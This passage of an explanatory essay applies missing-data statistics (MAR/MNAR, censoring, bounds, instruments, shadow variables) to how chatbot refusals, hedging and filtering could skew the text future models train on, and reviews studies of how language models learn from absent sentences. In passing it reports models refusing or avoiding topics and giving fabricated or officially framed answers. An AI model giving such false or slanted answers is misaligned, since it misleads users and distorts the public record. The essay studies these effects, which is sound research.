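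Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as sample selection bias, and often assume the easier case, in which selection does not depend on the outcome once the other features are known. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021), for instance, focuses on this case. In epidemiology, *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) explains that complete cases give unbiased results for most regression models under the same condition, even when some of the data are missing not at random (MNAR). For example, forum posts that vanish without any record of their venue are strictly MNAR, because their absence depends on an unobserved venue, but the successor can still learn the right proportions for each venue. Whether selection depends on what a text says, once its context is fixed, is therefore a more useful guide to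 distortion than which standard label applies.

*How to be fair?* (2024) proves that when there are only two outcomes, selection multiplies the odds of one outcome by its survival rate divided by the other's. The odds here are the ratio of risky accounts to safe ones, which starts at 600/400 = 1.5. A quarter of the risky accounts and all of the safe ones survive, so the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the risky share falls from 60% to 0.375/1.375 = 27.3%.

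The same multiplication applies within each venue. The forum's odds of 4 become 1 and the news odds of 2/3 become 1/6, so the forum's odds are still six times as high. A successor could therefore greatly underestimate how often people call the product risky while correctly learning that forum users are more negative than journalists. Hughes and colleagues describe this exception for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The exception no longer holds if losses depend on the combination of venue and verdict. If only half of the risky news items disappeared while the forum still lost three quarters of its risky posts, the forum's odds would be only three times as high.

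In the MAR example, a successor must also be able to tell the venues apart. If the developer's cleaning software removes site names and the writing style doesn't reveal the venue, the model has only a mixed pool in which 46.7% of accounts call the product risky. The mix also matters when a user asks about the product without mentioning a venue.

### Censored and truncated text

The losses described so far may or may not leave a record. *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (2025) calls data censored when observers can detect an event but not its value, and truncated when they neither observe the event nor know how many they missed. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) gives an example of each. When a client's loss exceeds the limit on an insurance policy, the insurer records the limit, so its data are censored. A study of obesity that leaves out everyone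 below a certain weight has truncated data.

A published refusal resembles censored data, since a reader can see that someone asked a question and got no answer. An unwritten page leaves no trace, so its loss is truncation. Suppose each of the 450 risky accounts lost in the MNAR example left a refusal in its place. A statistician could count the refusals and calculate the furthest the true share could be from 27.3%. Without them, the statistician couldn't tell whether the 550 remaining accounts came from an original 1,000 or 10,000.

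The number of refusals in a real corpus would be a poor measure of how much text is missing. One person may post the same refusal on several pages, most people who get one post nothing, and a developer's filters may remove repeats. Pretraining also treats refusals as ordinary text rather than as markers of missing data, so the successor would train on 45% refusals, 40% safe accounts and 15% risky ones. It might learn to refuse about as often as refusals appear in the corpus, without learning that anything is missing.

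Hedged answers fall between observed and missing data. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) discusses a framework for "coarse data", observations that narrow down the possibilities without settling on one. A page saying that opinions on the product differ is compatible with either verdict, so an analyst could treat it as partly missing, but a language model would just learn the vague sentence. If models soften reports that the product is risky more often than reports that it is safe, the clear verdicts left in the corpus lean towards safe, much as if some reports of risk had disappeared.

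Replacing the lost accounts with false ones is worse than either. If 450 accounts calling the product safe replaced the 450 lost ones, only 150 of 1,000 accounts (15%) would describe the product as risky. The definitions of missing data do not cover this case, because nothing looks missing. The problem is closer to what machine-learning researchers call label bias, where the recorded outcome is wrong. The fabricated answers that Pan and Xu found, and the official framing that Yang and colleagues found in image-reading models, would both have this effect if people published them.

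### Sorting the routes

Missing translations cause a similar problem when researchers compare languages. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, compared how well language models predict the same content in 69 languages, using Bibles and European Parliament debates. If the English version lacks a difficult sentence, simply adding up the difficulty of each sentence makes English look easier than it is. Their method allowed for missing translations only if they were missing completely at random (MCAR). The researchers admit this is rarely true, because translators may skip difficult or distinctive sentences.

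Mielke and colleagues call a gap MAR when it depends on the original sentence, and MNAR when someone translates the sentence and then deletes the translation because of something in it. To limit the problem, they used text available in every language where they could, which left only 14% of the parliamentary passages that had passed their initial cleaning.

Refusals divide in much the same way. The missing text depends on the question if a model turns down a request as soon as it reads it, as when a translator skips a sentence, but on the answer if a filter blocks a finished response, as when someone deletes a translation. OpenAI's switch to scoring answers probably makes the missing text depend more on the content of the answers, although it should also reduce how much is missing.

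The table applies this reasoning to the five routes by which refusal or avoidance affects the corpus. Nobody has measured the selection probabilities, so the classifications are judgements about how each route works.

| Route | What the loss depends on | Likely mechanism | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused writer gives up | The request, and the writer's persistence | Close to MAR if models refuse the whole topic; MNAR if they refuse some claims more than others | None, so truncated |
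| A thin text replaces a detailed one | The details the model withholds | MNAR | A page that appears to cover the topic |
| Someone publishes a refusal | The request, and whether the refusal seems worth posting | The same as when a writer gives up | A partial one, so partly censored |
| A private chat replaces a public post | The subject, and whether the chatbot solved the problem | MAR if the subject alone decides; otherwise MNAR | None in public, but the chatbot's owner may have a log |
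| A model filters or writes the corpus | The words on the page, or the model's own caution | Usually MNAR for outsiders | The developer can keep the pages it rejects |

The first row is the hardest to settle. If a model refused every question about a protest at the same rate, whatever the answer, the protest would appear less often in the corpus, but the account of it wouldn't necessarily change. But models seem to be more selective, as in the avoidance that Pan and Xu found and in GPT-5's reply about the firing circuit. What those models left out depended on the content, so the remaining text would probably be skewed as well as scarcer. People who already know a subject well may also publish despite a refusal, which would skew the text further.

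Private chats can skew the public record even if the chatbot never refuses. For example, a successor trained only on the questions people still post on the Ethereum developers' forum would probably overestimate how hard the average programming problem is.

The developer controls filtering, which gives researchers one advantage. A developer can store rejected pages, see exactly what it removed and estimate π(*x*) directly, while someone who sees only the finished corpus cannot do the same. These records would help with any later repair.

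### Are refusals ever missing completely at random?

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) puts safety refusals in two incompatible categories of missing data. Qu, Heng and colleagues built a method for estimating models' abilities and questions' difficulty from a grid of right and wrong answers, then simulated each kind of missing data to see how the method handled blanks. They listed safety refusals, slow connections and exceeded rate limits as causes of blanks that are missing completely at random (MCAR), because they considered all three external failures. But to simulate blanks that are missing not at random (MNAR), they hid every wrong answer to certain questions, and described this as imitating questions that trigger models' safety mechanisms.

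The MCAR label is hard to justify. It would mean that a refusal was equally likely for every model and question, which does not fit the wide differences that Pan and Xu found. An external cause does not make a refusal random either, because a filter outside the model still responds to the content of the question. Carpenter and Kenward illustrate this kind of mistake with a patient who leaves a trial after "falling" under a bus. In a psychiatric trial, this apparent accident may be a sign that the treatment is failing.

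MAR is easier to defend because, given the model and the question, a refusal on a mathematics test could plausibly be unrelated to whether the answer would have been correct. The mislabelling probably does little harm to Qu and colleagues' results, because their method remained accurate in all three kinds of simulation. It would matter more in a study that used the label to justify discarding refusals.

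Some blanks in models' answers do look closer to random. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports that when five models answered student questionnaires, 13.9% to 35.4% of the data were missing, depending on the model. The paper attributes the gaps mainly to an item's position in the questionnaire and to limits on the models' memory or output length. Those causes have little to do with what the missing answers would have been.

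Refusals to answer questions about opinions and values need more caution. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis, then reruns it with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. This check is useful but assumes that the missing answers resemble the ones the models gave, so it cannot show whether a model refuses precisely when its answer would have been unusual.

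*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes people's missing survey answers as typically missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. It imitates this in one test by deleting more answers from respondents who were less prepared for disasters. MNAR is probably the better starting assumption for safety refusals too, because developers train models to refuse largely because of what the answers would contain.

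## When can the content of missing text be worked out from what remains?

An analyst might be able to infer the original corpus from a skewed one, depending on how the text was lost and what the analyst knows from other sources.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observed data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. A quantity is not identifiable if originals with different values of it would produce identical observations, even with unlimited data of the same kind. The risky share in the 1,000-account example is not identifiable, because the same 550 surviving accounts fit originals with different shares. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) gives the general rule that data missing not at random (MNAR) do not identify such quantities unless the analyst adds assumptions.

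### What weighting can restore

Suppose the analyst somehow knows that a quarter of the risky accounts survive and all of the safe ones do. Each surviving risky account stands for four originals, and each safe one for itself. That gives 150 × 4 = 600 risky accounts and 400 × 1 = 400 safe ones, so the risky share returns to 60%. This method, inverse-probability weighting, counts each observed text 1/π(*x*) times.

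This weighting works only if every kind of text has some chance of reaching the corpus, a condition called positivity. Suppose 50 of the 600 risky accounts described a battery fire, and refusals and filters together stopped every one. For those accounts π(*x*) is zero, so the weight would be 1/0, and the corpus contains no fire report to apply it to. Extra weight on the other complaints could restore the number of risky accounts, but none of them would mention a fire. A very small π(*x*) is nearly as bad. If each fire report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, the estimated number of fires is zero if none survives and a thousand if one does.

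Positivity probably holds for most subjects that models refuse, because older pages, other models and persistent writers still supply some text. It is more doubtful for specific details of recent events, especially where a government also suppresses those details.

Analysts can sometimes do without positivity if they know the mathematical shape of the data. *Learning High-dimensional Gaussians from Censored Data* (Bhattacharyya, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for measurements that follow bell curves and are visible only when they fall in known ranges. The algorithm recovers the averages and correlations to any desired accuracy, as long as each pair of measurements appears together often enough. This works because the visible part of a bell curve determines the rest, but nobody has a comparable formula for what people write about battery fires.

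### Drawing the causes of missing data

Mohan and Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, use diagrams to work out which quantities an analyst can recover from incomplete data. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable with missing values has an indicator *R* for whether its value is observed. A quantity is recoverable if some procedure would estimate it correctly, given enough of the incomplete data.

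Their main example is a school that knows every pupil's age and gender but only some pupils' weight. Suppose older teenagers tend to keep their weight to themselves, whatever it is:

Gender → Obesity ← Age → *R*

Within each age group, the pupils who answered resemble those who didn't. The school can therefore calculate the mix of gender and obesity among those who answered at each age, then combine the age groups in proportion to their true sizes:

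P(gender, obesity, age) = P(gender, obesity | age, *R* = 1) × P(age)

Now suppose pupils hide their weight because they are obese:

Gender → Obesity ← Age, and Obesity → *R*

The pupils who answered are no longer typical of their age group. Mohan and Pearl show that in this case no algorithm can recover the full distribution, however large the sample. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) uses the term self-masking for a variable that causes its own gaps.

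When the diagrams are applied to the product accounts, venue takes the place of age and verdict takes the place of obesity. If the losses depend only on venue, the distribution is recoverable in principle. But the school has a row for every pupil, including those who didn't answer, while a corpus has no rows for unwritten pages, so the original mix of forum posts and news items has to come from another source. If models refuse to write risky verdicts in particular, the losses depend on the verdict itself, and even knowing the original mix wouldn't be enough.

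MNAR data can sometimes be recovered. Suppose people in poor health tend to skip a survey's question about income, while people with high incomes tend to skip its question about health. An analyst can use everyone who answered the health question to estimate how often people at each level of health reveal their income. The analyst can then use everyone who answered the income question to estimate how often people at each income level reveal their health. Multiplying the two rates gives each person's chance of answering both questions, which is used to calculate the weights. The calculation fails if income also affects whether people reveal their income, or if skipping one question makes people more likely to skip the other.

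### Why the corpus alone cannot settle the question

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that no general test can tell data that are missing at random (MAR) from data that are not. They start with an MNAR model that an analyst has fitted to incomplete data and split it into three factors, where *r* is the pattern of gaps:

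*f*(*y*ₒ | *r*) × *f*(*r*) × *f*(*y*ₘ | *y*ₒ, *r*)

The factors *f*(*y*ₒ | *r*) and *f*(*r*) describe the observed values and the gaps, so the analyst can check them against the data. The factor *f*(*y*ₘ | *y*ₒ, *r*) predicts the missing values for people with a particular pattern of gaps, and the data can't be used to check it. The proof replaces it with *f*(*y*ₘ | *y*ₒ), the same model's prediction for people in general. This gives a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well as the original. A test can still favour a particular MNAR model over a particular MAR model, but that MNAR model will always have a MAR counterpart with the same fit.

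Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians a month before the country's plebiscite on independence. The government counted anyone who stayed at home as a "no", so the aim was to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote "yes". About a quarter answered "don't know" to at least one of those two questions. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%, and even models that matched the observed answers perfectly filled in the missing ones very differently. Dropping the incomplete answers gave 92.8%, which is impossible because the figure would be only 90.4% even if every "don't know" meant "yes".

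The plebiscite result was 88.5%. The MAR counterparts of the four best-fitting models all gave 89.2%, and the paper concludes that MAR is a sensible main assumption for this survey. But that conclusion depended on knowing the plebiscite result, and someone studying a corpus rarely has a comparable check. Undecided voters are also a poor guide to safety refusals, which developers deliberately tie to the content of the answer.

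*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that the MAR counterpart, which always reproduces the observed data, implies the same population exactly when the losses meet a condition that can be weaker than MAR. Some MNAR data meet this condition, so ordinary methods still give correct answers about the population. The condition is weaker than MAR only if records can be incomplete in at least two ways. Whole pages are either in the corpus or not, so for them it is no weaker.

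Analysts can sometimes rule out an explanation of the gaps if it is specific enough. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that data could contradict some missingness graphs, which represent assumptions about why values are missing. With two yes-or-no variables that can both have gaps, the observed proportions can vary in eight independent ways, but the paper's examples have only seven adjustable parameters, so they cannot fit every possible set of proportions. Passing such a test does not prove that a graph is right, and the test needs records in which some fields are visible and others missing. Someone who has only the finished pages can always explain a shortage of accounts describing the product as risky by supposing that few people thought it was.

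### Bounds instead of a single answer

An analyst who cannot find one correct value can still work out which values are possible. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, obtains bounds by assuming first that none of the missing cases have the property of interest, and then that all of them do:

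P(risky | *R* = 1)P(*R* = 1) ≤ P(risky) ≤ P(risky | *R* = 1)P(*R* = 1) + P(*R* = 0)

In the MNAR example, the 550 surviving accounts include 150 risky ones. If the analyst knows that there were originally 1,000, the true share is at least 150/1,000 = 15% and at most (150 + 450)/1,000 = 60%. The truth is at the very top of this range because every missing account was risky. The bounds depend heavily on the original total:

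| Original total | Missing accounts | Lowest possible risky share | Highest possible risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 15% | 60% |
| 5,500 | 4,950 | 2.7% | 92.7% |
| Unknown | Unknown | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The bounds are useless without a total, or at least an upper limit on it. A corpus provides neither, so an estimate of how much text is missing is useful even if it gives no information about the content.

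The width of the range equals the share of text that is missing, so the range is narrow if refusals are rare. Using the earlier figures of 35% AI-written text and a 3.3% refusal rate, about 1.2% of new text on a subject would go missing. Losing those pages could change the share of risky accounts, or any other share, by at most 1.2 percentage points, whatever the pages contained. This limit does not cover false text that takes their place. Even within this limit, a detail that appeared in only 1% of the original pages could disappear completely, so refusals are a bigger danger to rare information than to the general balance of opinion.

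Mild assumptions narrow the range further. If the analyst assumes that risky accounts were at least as likely to disappear as safe ones, the true share cannot be below the 27.3% in the corpus, so the range becomes 27.3% to 60%. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

### Assuming how selection works

A selection model specifies how the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives the example of a trial in which the chance that a patient's data are missing doubles with each 0.1 fall in quality of life. The best-known version, which James Heckman published in 1979, has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the analyst sees it. Unmeasured causes can affect both, and Heckman's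 model assumes these causes follow a joint bell-shaped distribution.

The assumed equations then have to supply information that the data lack. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* fitted a selection model to a trial of an internet-based programme for quitting smoking. The model was identifiable only because the researchers assumed straight-line effects and no interactions. The coefficient for the outcome's effect on its own chance of being observed was 1.561, with a standard error of 3.535. The usual 95% interval runs from a roughly 200-fold decrease in the odds of observation to a nearly 5,000-fold increase, so the trial revealed almost nothing about why its data were missing. A similar model of web text might assume that each extra technical detail halves a page's chance of publication, but nobody has evidence for such a rule.

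### Could refusal policies serve as instruments?

An instrument is a recorded factor that affects whether an outcome goes missing but has no connection with the outcome. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana. Many people did not take the survey's HIV test, possibly for reasons related to their risk of infection. The survey assigned interviewers at random, and some were better at persuading people to take the test. An interviewer's experience could affect whether a result was missing, but not whether the person had HIV.

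Something similar might work for text. Suppose two groups of 1,000 writers have the same mix of opinions about the product but use different models. One model suppresses risky accounts, leaving 150 risky and 400 safe ones, as before, with bounds of 15% to 60%. The other tends to avoid endorsing products, leaving 540 risky and 200 safe accounts, with bounds of 54% to 80%. Since the true share is the same in both groups, it must lie between 54% and 60%. If the two ranges did not overlap, the assumption that the groups were alike would be wrong. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) also describes using instruments to narrow the range.

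Getting a single value takes more. Robins and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, work out the exact conditions under which an instrument recovers the full distribution. Zhang and colleagues assume that the instrument multiplies everyone's chance of being missing by the same factor, whatever their hidden reasons. Suppose a model's developer changes its policy and halves the loss of every kind of account. The survivors rise from 150 risky and 400 safe accounts to 375 and 400. Dividing the increase in risky accounts by the increase in all accounts gives the risky share of those still missing:

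(375 − 150) / (775 − 550) = 1

All of the missing accounts were therefore risky, and the original share was 60%. If the new policy allowed mild complaints but still blocked severe ones, the newly visible accounts would be a poor guide to those still missing. The calculation also requires the original total of 1,000, which a corpus does not record.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the refusal policy is unrelated to what people would otherwise have written. It clearly fails for comparisons between languages. DeepSeek refuses more questions about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English, but people writing in Chinese also face state censorship and may hold different views from people writing in English. Comparisons between models are little better, because people choose which model to use, and models can differ in knowledge and writing style as well as in what they refuse.

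The timing of changes in refusals is more promising. GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel increased suddenly in August 2025 without an announcement, so writers could not have planned around the change. But developers may change a policy in response to news that also changes what people want to write, and an update can alter more than refusals. The closest match to the Botswana survey would be an experiment in which a developer randomly assigned users to versions of a model that differed only in refusal policy, then traced what those users published. Even then, the effect might be too small to detect if most writers who were refused found the material elsewhere.

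### Shadow variables and follow-up samples

A shadow variable is related to the missing outcome but, once that outcome is fixed, unrelated to whether it goes missing. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) also calls it a "nonresponse instrument", although it works differently from the instruments above. Suppose the product's maker knows which of the 1,000 writers returned it. Among the surviving accounts, 80% of the people who called it risky had returned it, as had 20% of those who called it safe. Across all 1,000 writers, 56% had. If θ is the true risky share,

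0.56 = 0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.6.

Mohan and Pearl solve a self-masking problem in the same way, using people's work experience to recover the distribution of incomes that some of them hide. The calculation assumes that, among people with the same verdict, those who returned the product were as likely to manage to publish as those who kept it. If angry customers who returned it were more persistent, the return rate might be 90% among surviving risky accounts but 80% among everyone who found the product risky. The same equation would then give θ = 51.4%.

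The method also needs a shadow variable detailed enough to separate the possible outcomes. A yes-or-no record of returns could not generally distinguish risky, safe and mixed verdicts. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) drops this requirement, but gives bounds instead of an exact answer. It considers customers who talk to a support service but may not leave a rating. A language model reads every conversation and assesses, for example, whether the service solved the problem. Its assessments can be biased or vague, but they must not predict who leaves a rating among customers with the same true rating and background.

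In partly simulated tests based on real customer-service conversations, this "weak" shadow variable narrowed the bounds by about 89%. The midpoints of the bounds were also about 41% more accurate than estimates from standard methods for MNAR data. The data can't confirm the key assumption, so Chen and colleagues also calculate how much the bounds widen as violations of it grow. They advise against asking the language model to consider a customer's history or personality. Those details might improve its guess about the rating, but they could also predict who leaves one.

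A developer could try this with private chats, which exist whether or not the user later publishes anything. A language model could read each writer's notes and estimate what the finished page would have said. But this model might be cautious in similar ways to the one that refused. If it described material vaguely whenever the other model had declined to write it up, its estimates would depend on the refusals themselves, which would break the assumption.

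Following up the missing cases requires less theory. Mohan and Pearl mention double sampling, in which researchers track down a random sample of nonrespondents and get their answers. If a developer traced 45 of the 450 writers whose accounts disappeared and all 45 had found the product risky, it could be 95% confident that at least about 57% of all the original writers had found it risky. This works only if the developer has a list of refused writers to sample from and nearly everyone in the sample replies.

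### Counting requests as well as pages

Even a perfect count of the pages on a subject doesn't explain why there are so few. People may rarely want to write about it, or they may often try and fail. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, analyses a similar ambiguity in how people learn which expressions their language allows. For example, speakers might use an expression on 21% of occasions because the chance to express its meaning arises 35% of the time and they choose that expression in 60% of those cases, or because the chance arises 70% of the time and they choose it in only 30%.

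Zhao proves that counting uses of an expression identifies only the product *qr*, where *q* is the probability that an opportunity to use it arises and *r* is the probability that the speaker then uses it. More counts make the estimate of the product more precise but don't separate *q* from *r*. If researchers also record each opportunity, they can estimate *q* from all occasions and *r* from the occasions when an opportunity arose. The proof assumes that the language permits the expression, that both probabilities stay constant and that the occasions are independent.

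Zhao does not discuss refusals, so applying the result to them is an inference. Let *q* be the probability that a request to a model concerns a particular subject, and *r* the probability that the model answers such a request fully. Counting full answers on the subject gives only the product *qr*, which could be low because people seldom ask about the subject or because the model seldom answers fully. A log that also includes the refused requests would distinguish these two cases.

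Such a log would still miss people who stopped asking because they expected a refusal, and it would not show whether writers who were refused published the material anyway. Avoidance could also distort the log, because the developer would overestimate *r* if it recorded GPT-5's partial reply about the firing circuit as a full answer.

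## Does a language model treat silence as evidence?

A successor model whose corpus contains no reports of battery fires might treat such fires as impossible or draw no conclusion about them. The reasonable response depends on how likely people would have been to report a fire and how likely their reports were to reach the corpus. Psychologists have described how an ideal learner would weigh both, which gives a standard for judging language models.

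### What an ideal learner would do

Suppose the claim that a product's battery can catch fire is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, one in ten texts about the product would mention it, and if it is false, none would. The chance that 20 independent texts all leave out a true claim is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to

0.9²⁰ / (0.9²⁰ + 1) = 0.122 / 1.122 ≈ 11%

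Now suppose the learner knows that nine in ten mentions never get published. Only one text in a hundred would then mention a true claim, so the same 20 texts are much weaker evidence:

0.99²⁰ / (0.99²⁰ + 1) = 0.818 / 1.818 ≈ 45%

This learner would need about 210 silent texts to reach 11%, whereas a learner who doesn't know about the withholding would reach it after 20 and be far too confident.

People seem to reason roughly this way. In two experiments, *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) asked participants to judge whether something they had not seen was impossible or just hadn't happened yet. The less they had expected an absence, the more weight they gave it, as Bayes' rule predicts.

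People also consider why evidence is missing. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), 100 students saw 20 small birds from an imaginary island, all with an invented property called "plaxium blood". Half read that the researchers had only had time to sample small birds. The others read that the researchers had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium blood. The second group was less willing to believe that other animals had it too.

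Both groups had seen the same birds, but only the second had reason to find the absence of other animals surprising. If half the animals with plaxium blood were not small birds, the chance of drawing 20 small birds in a row from all the positive animals would be about one in a million. In the first group's sample, other animals could never have appeared, so their absence was not evidence. Hayes and colleagues represent this difference with a function *S*(*d*), which is 1 for observations that could have reached the learner and 0 for those that could not. The selection probability π(*x*) is a graded version of *S*(*d*). A successor trained on a corpus with gaps would be in the first group's position, except that it would not have been told how its sample was selected.

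The battery example assumed that the 20 texts were independent and that the learner knew how often a true claim would appear. Zhao examines what happens without those assumptions when a learner never hears a particular expression and is trying to work out whether the language allows it. If the learner knows the rate of use, the evidence against the expression grows in proportion to the number of omissions. If the rate is uncertain but constant within one setting, such as one speaker's conversations, the evidence grows only with the logarithm of that number, because a single low rate could explain all the omissions.

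The same calculation applies to websites. Suppose the learner expects a true claim to appear in 10% of texts on average, but thinks the rate varies between sites and is more often low than high. (The figures below use a Beta(1, 9) distribution for each site's rate.)

| Source of the 20 silent texts | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One site | 24% |
| Four sites, five texts each | 15% |
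| Twenty sites, one text each | 11% |

After 200 silent texts from one site, this learner would still give the claim a 4% chance, while a learner sure of the 10% rate would put it below one in a billion. Zhao doesn't discuss chatbots, but the result suggests that silent texts on twenty sites are weaker evidence if their authors all used the same model, because one refusal policy could explain all the silences.

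Silence is also stronger evidence on a subject that people normally write about a lot. In one of Zhao's examples, a learner gives one expression a 90% chance of being permitted and another a 60% chance, but expects to hear the first on 30% of occasions and the second on only 4%. After six occasions without hearing either, the learner considers the first less likely to be permitted than the second. Refusals could therefore be most misleading on popular subjects, where a reader unaware of the refusals would expect any true claim to appear.

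### How next-word training handles an absence

At each position in a text, training penalises a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the average penalty, called cross-entropy, treats the text as a sample from the true distribution of the language. Cross-entropy therefore does not adjust for refusals.

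The probabilities of all the possible next words must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. The model computes a score for each word and converts the scores to probabilities. If the model gave word *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, training pushes that word's score

- up in proportion to 1 − *pᵢ*, if it came next;
- down in proportion to *pᵢ*, if it did not.

Suppose a model completes "The battery is" with "safe" 50% of the time, "risky" 30% of the time and other words 20% of the time. If the training text continues with "safe", one large training step (with a step size of 1) changes these probabilities to 68%, 18% and 14%. Real steps are much smaller and change the probabilities indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights, but they shift them in the same direction.

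An unseen continuation therefore loses probability whenever something else appears in its place. This is similar to what the ideal learner does, but "risky" loses just as much whether the writer had no complaint or a chatbot had declined to write one. This can also only happen in a text where the word could have appeared. If nobody writes about the battery, no training step directly lowers the probability of "risky", and the model relies on what it has learned from other text.

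Learning that people rarely mention fires is also different from learning that fires rarely happen. A model could predict that most product pages won't mention a fire and still answer a direct question about fires correctly, if enough other text supported the answer. It could also learn from articles about censorship or chatbots that people leave some subjects out. But training rewards it for using that knowledge only where it helps predict text.

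A language model uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so text about one thing can affect what it predicts about another. Reports of fires in similar batteries could raise the fire risk it predicts for a particular battery, even if no text mentions that risk. Most research on the balance between this effect and the effect of silence has been on grammar, where researchers can remove every known example of a pattern from the training text and train a new model on the rest.

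### What happens when sentences are missing

Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" and later stop, although adults rarely correct them. One explanation, called preemption, is that they hear "Mom made the baby laugh" where the shorter form would have meant the same thing, and conclude that the shorter form must be wrong. According to a rival explanation, entrenchment, any use of "laugh" counts as evidence against that form, including "the baby laughed". Preemption is closer to the ideal learner, because it counts only the occasions when a speaker could have used the missing form. Zhao reanalysed experiments in which adults and children learned artificial languages, and found that learners were more reluctant to extend a familiar word when a competing form had the same meaning.

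In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested whether language models learn this way. They used a corpus of 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and studied six verbs (*go*, *laugh*, *cry*, *sleep*, *sneeze* and *smile*). For each verb, they made one copy of the corpus without sentences like "made the baby laugh", and another without an equal number of the verb's other uses. They trained five models with 115 million parameters each on every copy, and measured the probability the models assigned to sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary", none of which were in the corpus.

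Removing "made the baby laugh" sentences from the training text generally made "Tommy laughed Mary" less likely, whereas preemption would have made it more likely. The alternative form had acted as evidence for the missing one. The team thinks the models learned that the two patterns go together because verbs such as *boil* appear in both ("she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil"). The team also checked models trained on the full corpus just before and after each batch of text containing a "made the baby laugh" sentence, and found that their predictions for the two patterns tended to rise and fall together.

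The result changed when Wang and colleagues removed all 7,452 such sentences, for every verb. The missing forms then tended to become more likely, as preemption predicts, but the effect was weak. For most of the six verbs, the effect was about as large when the team removed these sentences only for verbs that, like *laugh*, do not normally take an object. The models may use absence as evidence, but across a whole class of similar verbs instead of one verb at a time.

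The findings for individual verbs are less certain. The effects for *sneeze* and *smile* reversed when the team repeated the experiment with a more standard tokenizer and without first reducing words to their basic forms. Those verbs had only 31 and 15 relevant sentences in the corpus.

Guo, Wu and Yiu earlier found strong preemption in language models, but they measured how much more likely the ordinary form was than the missing one. Wang and colleagues point out that more examples of the ordinary form would widen that difference even if the missing form became no less likely. Researchers testing a successor model could make the same mistake. If the model prefers an official account of a protest to an eyewitness one, it may have become more familiar with the official account without having learned anything against the eyewitness one.

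A model can learn a pattern it has never seen. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which a singular "a" goes with a plural noun. They trained models on a corpus of 100 million words, with and without the 2,448 sentences in which they had detected the pattern. To pass each test, a model had to rate a new example of the pattern above four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests. Models trained without these sentences passed 47%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

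Misra and Mahowald traced much of this to related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single amount. Models that had seen no examples of the main pattern rated it as less likely when these phrases were also missing from their training data. In another test, the researchers replaced every example with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that corpus still passed about 43% of the tests for the correct order. Other English sentences still supported the correct order, so the wrong one barely displaced it.

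A larger study suggests that such indirect support is common. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and looked at 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they estimated how much every training sentence helped and set aside the direct examples. They then retrained the models without the 60,000 most helpful remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

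Removing the indirect sentences that helped a model learn a pattern lowered its accuracy on that pattern by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random, even though the direct examples were still in the corpus. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct ones. Removing the sentences that helped with one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. A count of the pages that mention a refused subject could therefore miss much of the text that helps a model learn about it.

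### Facts that people leave unsaid

Ordinary writing has gaps too, because people rarely mention what everyone knows. Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrates it with counts from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "exhaled" 169,000 times, so someone who took the counts literally would think that murder was more common than breathing out. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time".

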